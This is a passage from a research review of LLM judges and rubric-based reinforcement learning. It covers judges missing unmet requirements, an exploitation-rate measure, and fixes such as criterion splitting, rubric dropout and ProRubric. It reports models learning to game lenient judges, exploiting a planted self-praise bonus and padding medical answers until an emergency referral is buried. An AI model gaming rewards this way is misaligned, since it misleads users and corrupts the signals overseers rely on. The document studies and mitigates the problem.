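Some judges are never shown the requirements they should be checking. For example, a company may put its rules in a system prompt but give the judge only the customer's message and the reply. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied what judges were shown on seven public benchmarks, keeping the judge and its prompt otherwise the same. On a test of whether documents support a claim, where guessing scores 0.5, three judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it couldn't make up for the missing document.

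The researchers then had models revise their answers using the judge's feedback. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B wrote 1,080 answers to IFEval prompts, with 1,664 constraints in total. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, commented on each answer, the model that wrote it revised it, and IFEval's program checked the result:

| Feedback to the model | Constraints met after one revision |
| --- | --- |
| (Before revision) | 84% |
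| Judge saw only the answer | 70% |
| No feedback, only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Judge saw the instruction too | 88% |
| The program's list of broken constraints | 90% |

When given feedback from the judge that saw only the answer, the models fixed 90 constraints and broke 331. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly criticised 185 of the 331, and the models broke the remaining 146 as a side effect of other edits. On a subset of 300 answers, the share of constraints met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three.

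Hiding the whole request from the judge is an extreme case. In a more realistic test on the same subset, the judge saw the user's request without its constraints, as if they were in a system prompt that the judge couldn't see. One revision lowered the share of constraints met by 8 points, and two repeats gave almost the same result. The main finding also held with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, with a drop of 8 to 12 points in three runs.

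The evidence is weaker beyond IFEval. On a question-answering test, feedback from a judge without the source material lowered accuracy from 77% to 73%, but an instruction to revise alone lowered it to 74%. On arithmetic, the loss from feedback could have been due to chance, and the instruction alone did far more harm. The revising models were also small, and stronger ones might ignore bad feedback.

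Gemini's feedback wasn't clearly better than a plain instruction to revise, even when Gemini was given the constraints. In one test, the judge was given the instruction and still faulted the answers on about half of the constraints they had met. Wen and colleagues found the opposite problem, leniency, possibly because their judges had to mark listed clauses as met or unmet, while this one had to report defects. The researchers also combined the complaints from three runs of the judge, which adds false complaints.

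### What checklists and programs can check

One way to catch an unmet requirement is to write down each clause and check it separately, with a program where possible. This works well when a clause states a mechanical rule, such as the letter's word limit or the case number on its last line. Purpura and colleagues used programs to check clauses about formatting, wording and syntax, and had GPT-4o-mini judge clauses about meaning, business or law one at a time. GPT-4o-mini's judgments had an agreement of 0.82 with people's.

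Models can write such programs if someone gives them the rule. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models simple rules about words, such as containing a double letter. The models turned these rules into code almost perfectly (an F1 of about 0.99), but did much worse when asked to list all the words that fit.

The models were much less reliable when they had to work out the checks from a description. The tests they wrote for programming tasks accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, often because the models had invented requirements. Discarding any set of tests that rejected a known correct program brought wrongful rejections down to 5% or less, but it left only 5% to 39% of the sets. These models wrote their tests without reasoning first, and results were mixed when models did reason first.

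Simple programs can't reliably check some clauses that sound mechanical. Wen and colleagues give the example of a request for ten titles of at most eight words each, where a program must first work out which parts of the answer are titles. A program that searches the manager's letter for the word "refund" would also pass a letter that refuses one.

A judge with a checklist suits that kind of clause better, because "Does the letter promise a refund?" has a clear answer. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested four open models on answers paired with one constraint each, and reports that models can reliably judge whether an answer satisfies a constraint. Requests with many clauses are harder to grade, and *MCJudgeBench* (2026) reports that judges' reliability varies with the number and type of constraints. For style and tone, a checklist shows the judge what to look at but doesn't define what counts as meeting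 the clause.

Neither method can catch a clause that nobody listed. People corrected the checklists in Wen and colleagues' benchmark, so judges may do worse with a list that a model wrote and nobody corrected. Having another model review the list may not help much. When Chen and colleagues planted mistakes in answer keys, model reviewers flagged keys with a wrong entry 30 percentage points more often than clean keys. They flagged keys with a missing entry only 9 points more often than clean keys, a difference that could be due to chance.

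An incomplete list of constraints can still be useful to a judge. When Kumar and colleagues showed the judge a random 63% of the constraints, revision raised the share of constraints met by 4.2 points, almost as much as the 4.8-point gain when the judge saw all of them. When the judge saw none, the share fell by 12 points.

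## Training graders that credit half of a two-part criterion

When a judge overlooks an unmet requirement, it scores that answer too high, and if a developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts, the mistake also affects later answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The most common error they found was giving full credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

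### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of its criteria that an LLM judge marked as met. The model saw the question but not the rubric, so the criteria weren't parts of the request, and the model had to learn from its rewards what a good answer should contain.

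Two runs, one in each subject, used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and two used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI. Every 25 training steps, a separate panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training, graded the model's answers to 300 test prompts per subject. The panel used the same rubrics and instructions as the training judge. On answers the model gave before training, GPT-4o-mini's grades matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B's grades matched it on 92% in both subjects.

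The panel is a better reference for evaluating GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, than GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger one. Against the verdicts of medical and science experts, the three panel members had average F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel members. When the panel and GPT-OSS-120B disagree, the panel may be wrong.

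### The exploitation rate

A rising reward can come from better answers or from more mistakes by the judge. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}^{(t)}\,J_{ik}^{(t)}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}^{(t)}}$$

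Here *w*ᵢₖ is the weight of criterion *k* for prompt *i*. *N*ᵢₖ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at check *t* but didn't at the previous check, and *J*ᵢₖ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the first, the exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%. The measure is conservative because a criterion counts toward the numerator only if every panel member rejects it.

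| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, nearly two thirds of the newly credited weight was for criteria that no panel member thought the answer had met. This share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for the versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

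The model did improve at first in the same medical run, with the panel's score rising from 0.25 to 0.38 before falling to 0.36. On HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 at the same point.

Some of the rise in the exploitation rate may come from how the rate is defined. Once real improvements stop, the judge's verdicts on borderline criteria will still vary from one check to the next, and these reversals will make up a larger share of the new credits. But the number of wrong credits also grew, so the definition can't explain all of the rise.

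### What the judges accepted

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion, the judge's reason for passing it and the panel's reasons for failing it, and wrote a sentence on what the judge hadn't enforced. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into types:

| Type of error | What the judge did | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing conjunct | Accepted A or B when the criterion asked for both | 32.9% |
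| Topical alignment | Accepted the right topic without the specific claim | 21.1% |
| Inferred content | Credited a claim that the answer never made | 17.9% |
| Missing support | Accepted a claim without the required reason, contrast or qualifier | 16.6% |
| Concept substitution | Accepted a related but different idea | about 8% |
| Incomplete enumeration | Accepted fewer items than the criterion required | about 3% |

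"Missing support" also counts as meeting half a criterion, since the answer makes the claim but leaves out the reason. Together, missing support, missing conjuncts and short lists account for just over half of the wrong credits.

The judges had instructions to pass a criterion with several parts only if the answer met all of them, except where the criterion introduced examples with words like "such as". They marked a whole rubric at once. When the researchers had judges mark one criterion at a time instead, agreement with the medical experts changed by less than 1.5 points, which suggests that marking the criteria together was not the main cause of oversights.

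Mahmoud and colleagues don't report how many of their criteria have two parts, so the 32.9% doesn't show that two-part criteria are especially easy to pass wrongly. In another medical benchmark, LiveMedBench, the share of such criteria varies widely with the definition. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) reports that a cautious program found requirements joined by "and" in about 9% of the benchmark's criteria, but that 59% contained some kind of "and" or "or". Judges wrongly pass two-part criteria far more often than others if the share in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics is near the low end of that range, but may not if it is near the high end.

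### A worked example

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a two-part criterion from RubricHub, the collection that supplied Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics. The criterion is for a question about the age at which children tend to get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. It requires the answer to say that the injury becomes much less common after age 5 and is very rare after age 7.

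Suppose the model writes four answers that differ only on this point, and the criterion is worth one point. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for the group and makes above-average answers more likely. The table gives each answer's reward minus the average:

| The answer mentions | Judge requires both parts | Judge accepts either part | Two criteria worth half a point each |
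| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both ages | +0.75 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Only age 5 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Only age 7 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Neither age | −0.25 | −0.75 | −0.50 |

A judge that accepts either part of a two-part criterion gives half-answers the same credit as complete ones. Training then encourages both equally, and nothing pushes the model to add the missing part. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, but this doesn't change which answers are encouraged and which are discouraged. Real rubrics have many other criteria, but Fan and Yoon (2026) found in *MetaRubric* that correcting credit wrongly given for a single criterion can turn an answer from one that training encourages into one that it discourages.

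Equal rewards can also make the more common answer even more common. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the rule for a simple case in which each of *N* prompts has its own parameters. If two answers to a prompt earn the same reward and have probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \frac{1}{N}(p_1 - p_2)(1 - V)$$

where *V* is the chance that the judge passes an answer to that prompt. The right-hand side is positive whenever the first answer is more common. If the model mentions only age 5 in 30% of its answers and both ages in 5%, training with the lenient judge would widen that difference. The half that survives would be the one the model already tends to write, which is probably the easier one.

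### Whether the model learned to stop halfway

The mix of errors barely changed during training. It was also much the same in both subjects and for both judges, even though GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B.

Missing conjuncts remained a steady share of the errors, which suggests that the model met more criteria of every kind, many only in part. If it had learned that half of a two-part criterion was enough, that share should have grown. In the medical run with the weak judge, the model's answers became about four times as long, so they probably touched on more of the rubric, and the judge kept making the same kinds of mistake.

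This evidence is indirect. The mix of errors would also stay the same if the model learned to exploit every kind of leniency at the same pace, and biases in the models that labelled the errors may have made the mix look steadier than it was. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the judges' similarity reflects fundamental limits of grading with rubrics, but the judges used the same rubrics, which could by itself produce a similar mix.

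Models did learn to exploit a flaw deliberately built into the reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a bonus to answers with an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The model came to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. In five of those six, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of when the exploitation began. Missing conjuncts show no comparable surge, but a lenient judge gives no bonus for them. It rewards a half-answer only as much as a complete one, so training encourages half-answers less than it encouraged self-praise in the experiment.

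Li and colleagues' main experiment suggests how the total number of errors could grow while the mix of error types stays the same. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem. At the start, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training cut this to 2.5%. When all 64 problems shared the same one, the share ended at 16%, a change within the margin of error, and at a higher learning rate it rose by 60 points. Training reinforces a mistake on problems where the checker accepts it and suppresses it on problems where the checker rejects it, so a mistake accepted everywhere is reinforced by every problem. Leniency towards half-answers is also widespread across problems, as are the other types of error. The comparison is loose, though, because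 half-answers to different medical questions have much less in common than one repeated wrong number.

### Preferences without the rubric

The panel also compared the strong-judge medical model with the original model from before this training. With the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. These are the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7:

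| Quality | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training improved only completeness. This fits the rubrics, which give 90.2% of their weight to including something and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims also rose.

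The instructions for the comparison without a rubric may exaggerate the preference for the original model. The panel had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it favours the original model's shorter answers. On HealthBench prompts, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding mistakes, the trained model's overall rating was only 0.24 points lower. The original model also won in science with the strong judge, though less decisively. No people took part in any of these comparisons.

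### Stronger judges and split criteria

A stronger judge clearly helps, but a newer model isn't necessarily strong enough. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that a judge had passed on a particular criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the edited answers whose originals it had credited, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. In one example, the criterion required the answer to ask where a patient lived, and the judge passed an answer that only noted that guidelines vary by region. When they trained a model with each of the two judges, its reward rose while its score from a panel of three stronger models fell. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that even GPT-5.4, a member of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, has passed a criterion about tidying up similar software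 tests when the coder had tidied only some of them.

As a remedy, Fan and Yoon ask the judge for three scores on each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. Removing these checks from their training method lowered its results by 1.2 and 2.6 points on two medical benchmarks, but they ran each version only once.

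Another remedy is to split each two-part criterion into two. In the worked example, this restores the complete answer's advantage, as the last column of the table shows. The judge then answers two simple questions, although it can still get either wrong. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) also includes a guide to writing criteria, which instructs models to test only one requirement at a time.

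But splitting a criterion gives half-answers half a point, where a strict judge would have given them none. To measure this effect, Dixit and Hosseini split criteria that demanded "all of the following" in HealthBench Professional, a set of clinicians' conversations with AI, and regraded the same answers. Scores rose by 18.9 points on the affected conversations because partial answers now earned some credit. Across the whole benchmark, six models' scores rose by 1.3 to 2.7 points, and their ranking stayed the same. In the worked example, the complete answer leads a half-answer by a full point with a strict judge, half a point after splitting, and nothing with a lenient judge. Splitting is therefore an improvement only if the judge would otherwise give half-answers full credit. It also makes little sense when one part is useless alone, such as the number in a drug dose without its unit.

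The direct evidence for splitting criteria is limited. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had a model break broad criteria into finer ones. GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing the better of two answers was 55.6% without a rubric and 66.8% with an ordinary rubric written with sample answers in view. Splitting and filtering the criteria raised it to 70.0%, and adjusting their weights raised it to 73.3%, so most of the gain came from having a rubric at all. Their method also splits criteria that too many answers pass, whether or not they have two parts. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether splitting lowers the exploitation rate.

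### Knowing when to stop

Developers can also stop training before the damage builds up, but the training judge's score won't tell them when, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that requires no judge, the self-internalization gap. They give the model the rubric and have it write ten answers to each prompt. They then compute how likely the model finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

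$$\Delta^{(t)} = \text{average of }\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o) - \ell^{\text{rubric}}(o)\right]$$

Here *o* is one of these answers, and each *ℓ* is its average log-probability per token, first given only the question and then given the rubric too. If the two values are −0.9 and −0.5, the gap is −0.4. A gap closer to zero means the model has become more likely to write such answers without seeing the rubric.

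In each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. For the three model sizes trained on medicine with GPT-4o-mini, stopping at the gap's peak left the panel's score at most 0.13% below its own peak. Stopping where the training judge's score was highest left it 0.45% to 1.81% below, so stopping at the right time helped only a little.

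The gap also can't show what a rubric leaves out. In the runs with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end, even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric.

The same experiment shows that the model could already meet most of the criteria. When given the rubric, the original model scored 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science, according to the panel. Without it, the model scored 0.25 and 0.30, and training with the weak judge never raised these scores above 0.38 and 0.36. The answers were therefore incomplete mainly because the model lacked information about the rubric's requirements, and the weak judge's rewards provided only a small part of that information.

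### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues, also at Scale AI, released Rubric Dropout in August 2026. At each training step, the method drops a random share of the criteria, but always keeps at least three, and scores every answer to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. A stock phrase that satisfies one generic criterion is then rewarded only some of the time. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

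They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the models' answers on HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The first three columns of scores are averages over steps 400 to 600, and the last is the highest score at any check:

| Model and subject | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout | Peak without dropout |
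| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In every row, the peak without dropout is higher than the late average with it. A peak is a single favourable measurement, so it may overstate the difference, but in science the differences are over 10 points. Stopping at the right time would have helped more than dropout, if the developer could identify that time from a signal such as the self-internalization gap or from regular checks by a stronger judge.

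Dropout also doesn't solve the problem of half-met criteria, because a lenient judge still gives full credit to those that stay in the reward. With 50% dropout, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited for the largest model fell from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science.

Repeated criteria weaken the method further. In the nursemaid's elbow rubric, three criteria concern the upper age limit. If each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout drops similarly worded criteria as a group. Yang and colleagues report that it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout.

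Most of these comparisons rest on one run per setting, but scores can differ by about 3 points between runs. Two runs of the 4B medical model with ordinary 50% dropout scored 26.2, which is the figure in the table, and 23.1, which is no better than training without dropout. Block Dropout's reported 2.8-point advantage for this model is based on the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, it was 1.1 points behind. The 8B model's gains of 6 to 7 points in science are less likely to be chance.

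## Rewards that let easy criteria make up for a missed important one

Most rubric rewards add up the judge's verdicts on each criterion, so they can favour a worse answer even when every verdict is correct. The shop manager's letter got three quarters of the marks even though it was unusable without the case number. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests what a model learns from such a reward and proposes an alternative, ProRubric.

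### One miss out of ten

Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if the judge marks criterion *i* as met and 0 if not, and let *w*ᵢ be its weight. The usual reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

with a limit that keeps it between 0 and 1. Negative weights are for things an answer should avoid.

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, and one of them is vital, such as telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. An answer that omits this advice but meets the other nine criteria scores 0.9. An answer that gives the advice but misses two minor points scores 0.8, so training favours the answer that omits it.

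ProRubric sorts the criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Suppose the vital criterion is in a group of four, and the other six form two groups of three. The answer without the ambulance loses the whole group of four and scores 0.6. The answer with two minor misses scores 0.7 if both are in the same group of three, but 0.4 if one is in each group of three. Grouping increases the penalty for minor misses too, so it doesn't always favour the answer with the vital advice.

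One rubric from the training data includes points that are easy to earn. The user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what could be causing it. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs is worth 10 points, and stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the user has just said, is worth 8.

Training a model to maximize its score encourages it to meet the easy criteria first. A reminder to drink water may earn as much as the right decision about emergency care, but the model can easily write the reminder and often gets the decision wrong. GRPO adds to this because a criterion affects the comparison between answers only if some of them meet it and others don't. With eight answers per question, as in this study, a criterion that the model meets half the time will separate the answers in over 99% of cases, while one that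 it meets 2% of the time will do so in about 15%.

### Older versions of the problem

Economists have described a similar problem in employee pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect to teach creative thinking, and factory workers paid per item may sacrifice quality for quantity.

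In one of their results, a homeowner hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure punctuality but not attention to detail, and the job is worthless without it. For a fixed wage, the contractor will do a certain amount of work and is willing to divide it as the homeowner prefers. If the homeowner offers any bonus for punctuality, the contractor puts all the effort into punctuality. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though punctuality is valuable and measurable.

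A rubric can at least include the vital criterion, so its fault is that it rewards easy and hard criteria equally. The closest thing to a fixed wage would be not training on the rubric at all. In the medical experiment described below, the model without rubric training gave more appropriate answers than any version trained on a rubric reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can encourage one task by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. ProRubric does something similar by withholding the points for easy criteria until the answer meets the other criteria in their group.

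*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who draft contracts, since both struggle to put everything they intend into a form that guides behaviour. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied the effects of leaving something out. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, a machine's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. They proved that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included attribute, and score better.

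Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement would raise those two to about 7.1 each and reduce the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. If the omitted attributes could fall without limit, the total could also fall without limit.

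A medical rubric that has no criteria for brevity or focus fits this model well, with the reader's attention as the limited resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell discuss two remedies: preventing the machine from changing the omitted attributes, and letting the person keep revising the objective. Researchers have tried rough versions of both in rubric training.

### Higher scores and worse medical answers

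The ProRubric researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with the weighted sum as the reward, and repeated the training three times. They then used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to give the model two scores on HealthBench. Rubric coverage is the score on criteria written for each question, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria that they kept out of training. These cover whether the answer is right for this user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

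Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the experiment, over half of the fall came in the first 50 of 300 training steps. Answers also became about four times as long.

One answer ran for 2,165 characters, or roughly 350 words, before telling the user to call 911. Another user wrote just "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One required any emergency referral to be brief and direct enough not to distract the user from seeking care. The other required the answer to ask for the missing facts or explain which circumstances call for emergency care. The model trained with ProRubric replied with 5,277 characters and met both criteria.

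Unlike the answer in the ten-criterion example, the answer in the 911 case included the vital advice, but placed it where a frightened reader might never reach it. A checklist gives the same credit wherever the advice appears.

The size of the fall depends heavily on the judge. It was 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19 with GPT-5.6-luna, and only 8 with Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training judge. No physicians rated the answers. On an existing set of physicians' verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a version of F1), but the gap was much wider on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

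The researchers also had two AI judges compare pairs of answers without a rubric. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna chose it 94% of the time. Mahmoud and colleagues had found the same kind of reversal with their panel.

### What each edit earns

The incentive was already visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale of 100:

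| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

With the weighted sum, a model would gain about six points by deleting the key advice and adding a medical term. Deleting the key advice lowers the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changes it.

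But the deletion also lowers the other two rewards only slightly. This may be because many groups had already failed and had no points left to lose, or because the judge didn't notice the deletion. In Fan and Yoon's test, judges still gave most of the credits after the required content was removed. Whatever the reason, the table shows much more clearly that grouping stops rewarding names than that it protects vital advice.

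### Other explanations for the fall

The researchers changed one part of the training at a time. Here are the main results for the 4-billion-parameter model, each an average of three runs except for the untrained model:

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
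| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted more | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong drift penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Weighted sum, plus a criterion on staying relevant | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain why appropriateness fell. However, even the shortened answers were over twice as long as the untrained model's, and the test didn't measure what would happen at the original length.

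As judges, GPT-5.6-luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked eleven models in nearly the same order. But this control changed only the judge that scored the finished answers. Doubao-mini supplied the reward in all of these runs, so its mistakes may have contributed to the fall. There is some sign that they did. On the untrained model's answers, 27.5% of all the physicians' criteria checked were passed by Doubao-lite but failed by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. After training, that share was about 45%.

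Training the model to imitate sample answers released with the rubrics raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the questions and criteria alone don't cause the fall. Each sample answer had the highest rubric score out of six, which suggests that mild selection on that score is harmless. Imitation also matched ProRubric's coverage, so it did better overall in medicine. However, it needs a supply of good answers, and it lowered the model's scores on other medical and science exams.

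A drift penalty lowers the reward as the model moves away from its original behaviour, which is a rough way to protect attributes the rubric omits. Weak penalties reduced coverage without improving appropriateness. The strongest penalty restored most of the appropriateness but kept only a third of the gain in coverage. A medium penalty combined with ProRubric gave a better compromise, with 30.5 for coverage and 48.0 for appropriateness.

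The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to duplicates and formatting, and penalized needless tests. In the ten-criterion example, tripling the vital criterion's weight would put the right answer ahead, by 0.83 to 0.75. In the experiment, the changes made no difference. The labels may have missed the criteria that mattered, but if the main problem were answers that failed vital criteria, heavier weights should have helped at least a little. The result fits better with padding, which makes good advice harder to find without removing it.

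### Grouped criteria and failure clauses

Grouping changes which improvements are worth making. Suppose group *k* has total weight *W*ₖ, and the model meets each criterion *i* independently with probability *p*ᵢ. The expected reward then rises with *p*ᵢ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j \in k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

In the example, the vital criterion's group has 40% of the weight. Suppose the model meets the vital criterion 10% of the time and each of the other three 90% of the time. As the model meets a criterion more often, its expected reward rises at a rate of 0.4 × 0.9³, or 0.29, for the vital criterion and 0.03 for each of the others. With a weighted sum, the rate would be 0.10 for all four. Grouping therefore makes the vital criterion the most rewarding one to improve, but only when the model usually meets the other three.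 If it met each of those only half the time, the rate for the vital criterion would be 0.05, half what it would be with the sum.

The training results only partly support this account. Groups that were one criterion short of complete were more likely to be complete by the end of training, as the formula predicts, but the same happened with the weighted sum.

For the car accident question, ProRubric sorts the 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). A language model rewrites each group as a short description that ends in a failure clause, which names something that voids the whole group. For example, an answer that presents the situation as non-urgent gets no points for the emergency group, whatever else it includes.

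The reward still adds up the groups, so an answer that fails the emergency group and passes the other three scores 75%. The possible causes are worth twice as much as recognizing the emergency.

The formula also describes a stricter reward than the one the researchers used. It multiplies separate verdicts, but in training the judge read each group's description and gave one verdict per group. This requires the judge to notice when only part of a description is met, which judges often fail to do. The most common error in Mahmoud and colleagues' study was passing a criterion when only half of it held. A program could multiply separate verdicts instead, but then one wrong rejection would reduce a group's score to zero.

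ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8, recovering about 11 of the 28 lost points without losing coverage. Grouping the criteria in their original wording recovered about 9, so most of the benefit didn't depend on rewriting them. Removing the failure clauses lowered the score by 2.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

Giving partial credit for each group worked about as well (36.3), and so did having the judge read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10 (36.7), so strictness doesn't seem to be what helps. None of these rewards gives points for a criterion by itself. It is a little surprising that the single score worked, because judges who give one overall verdict often overlook unmet clauses, but this judge was given the checklist.

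Adding one criterion to the ordinary sum also worked nearly as well as grouping. The criterion required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, and it had the same weight as an average ProRubric group. Appropriateness rose by 8 points, and reached 43.1 when the criterion was combined with grouping. This supports the rival explanation, from Mahmoud and colleagues, that rubrics leave out important faults. The researchers don't count the criterion as part of their method, because it is close to what the physicians' criteria check. The training judge also applied it badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked a sample of the untrained model's answers that the judge had failed on this criterion, and found about half of the failures unwarranted.

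Even with ProRubric, the model's answers were over three times as long after training as before. In a small test on 35 medical answers, adding correct material that nobody asked for raised the weighted sum by 41 points and ProRubric's reward by 49.

### Science, dialogue and writing

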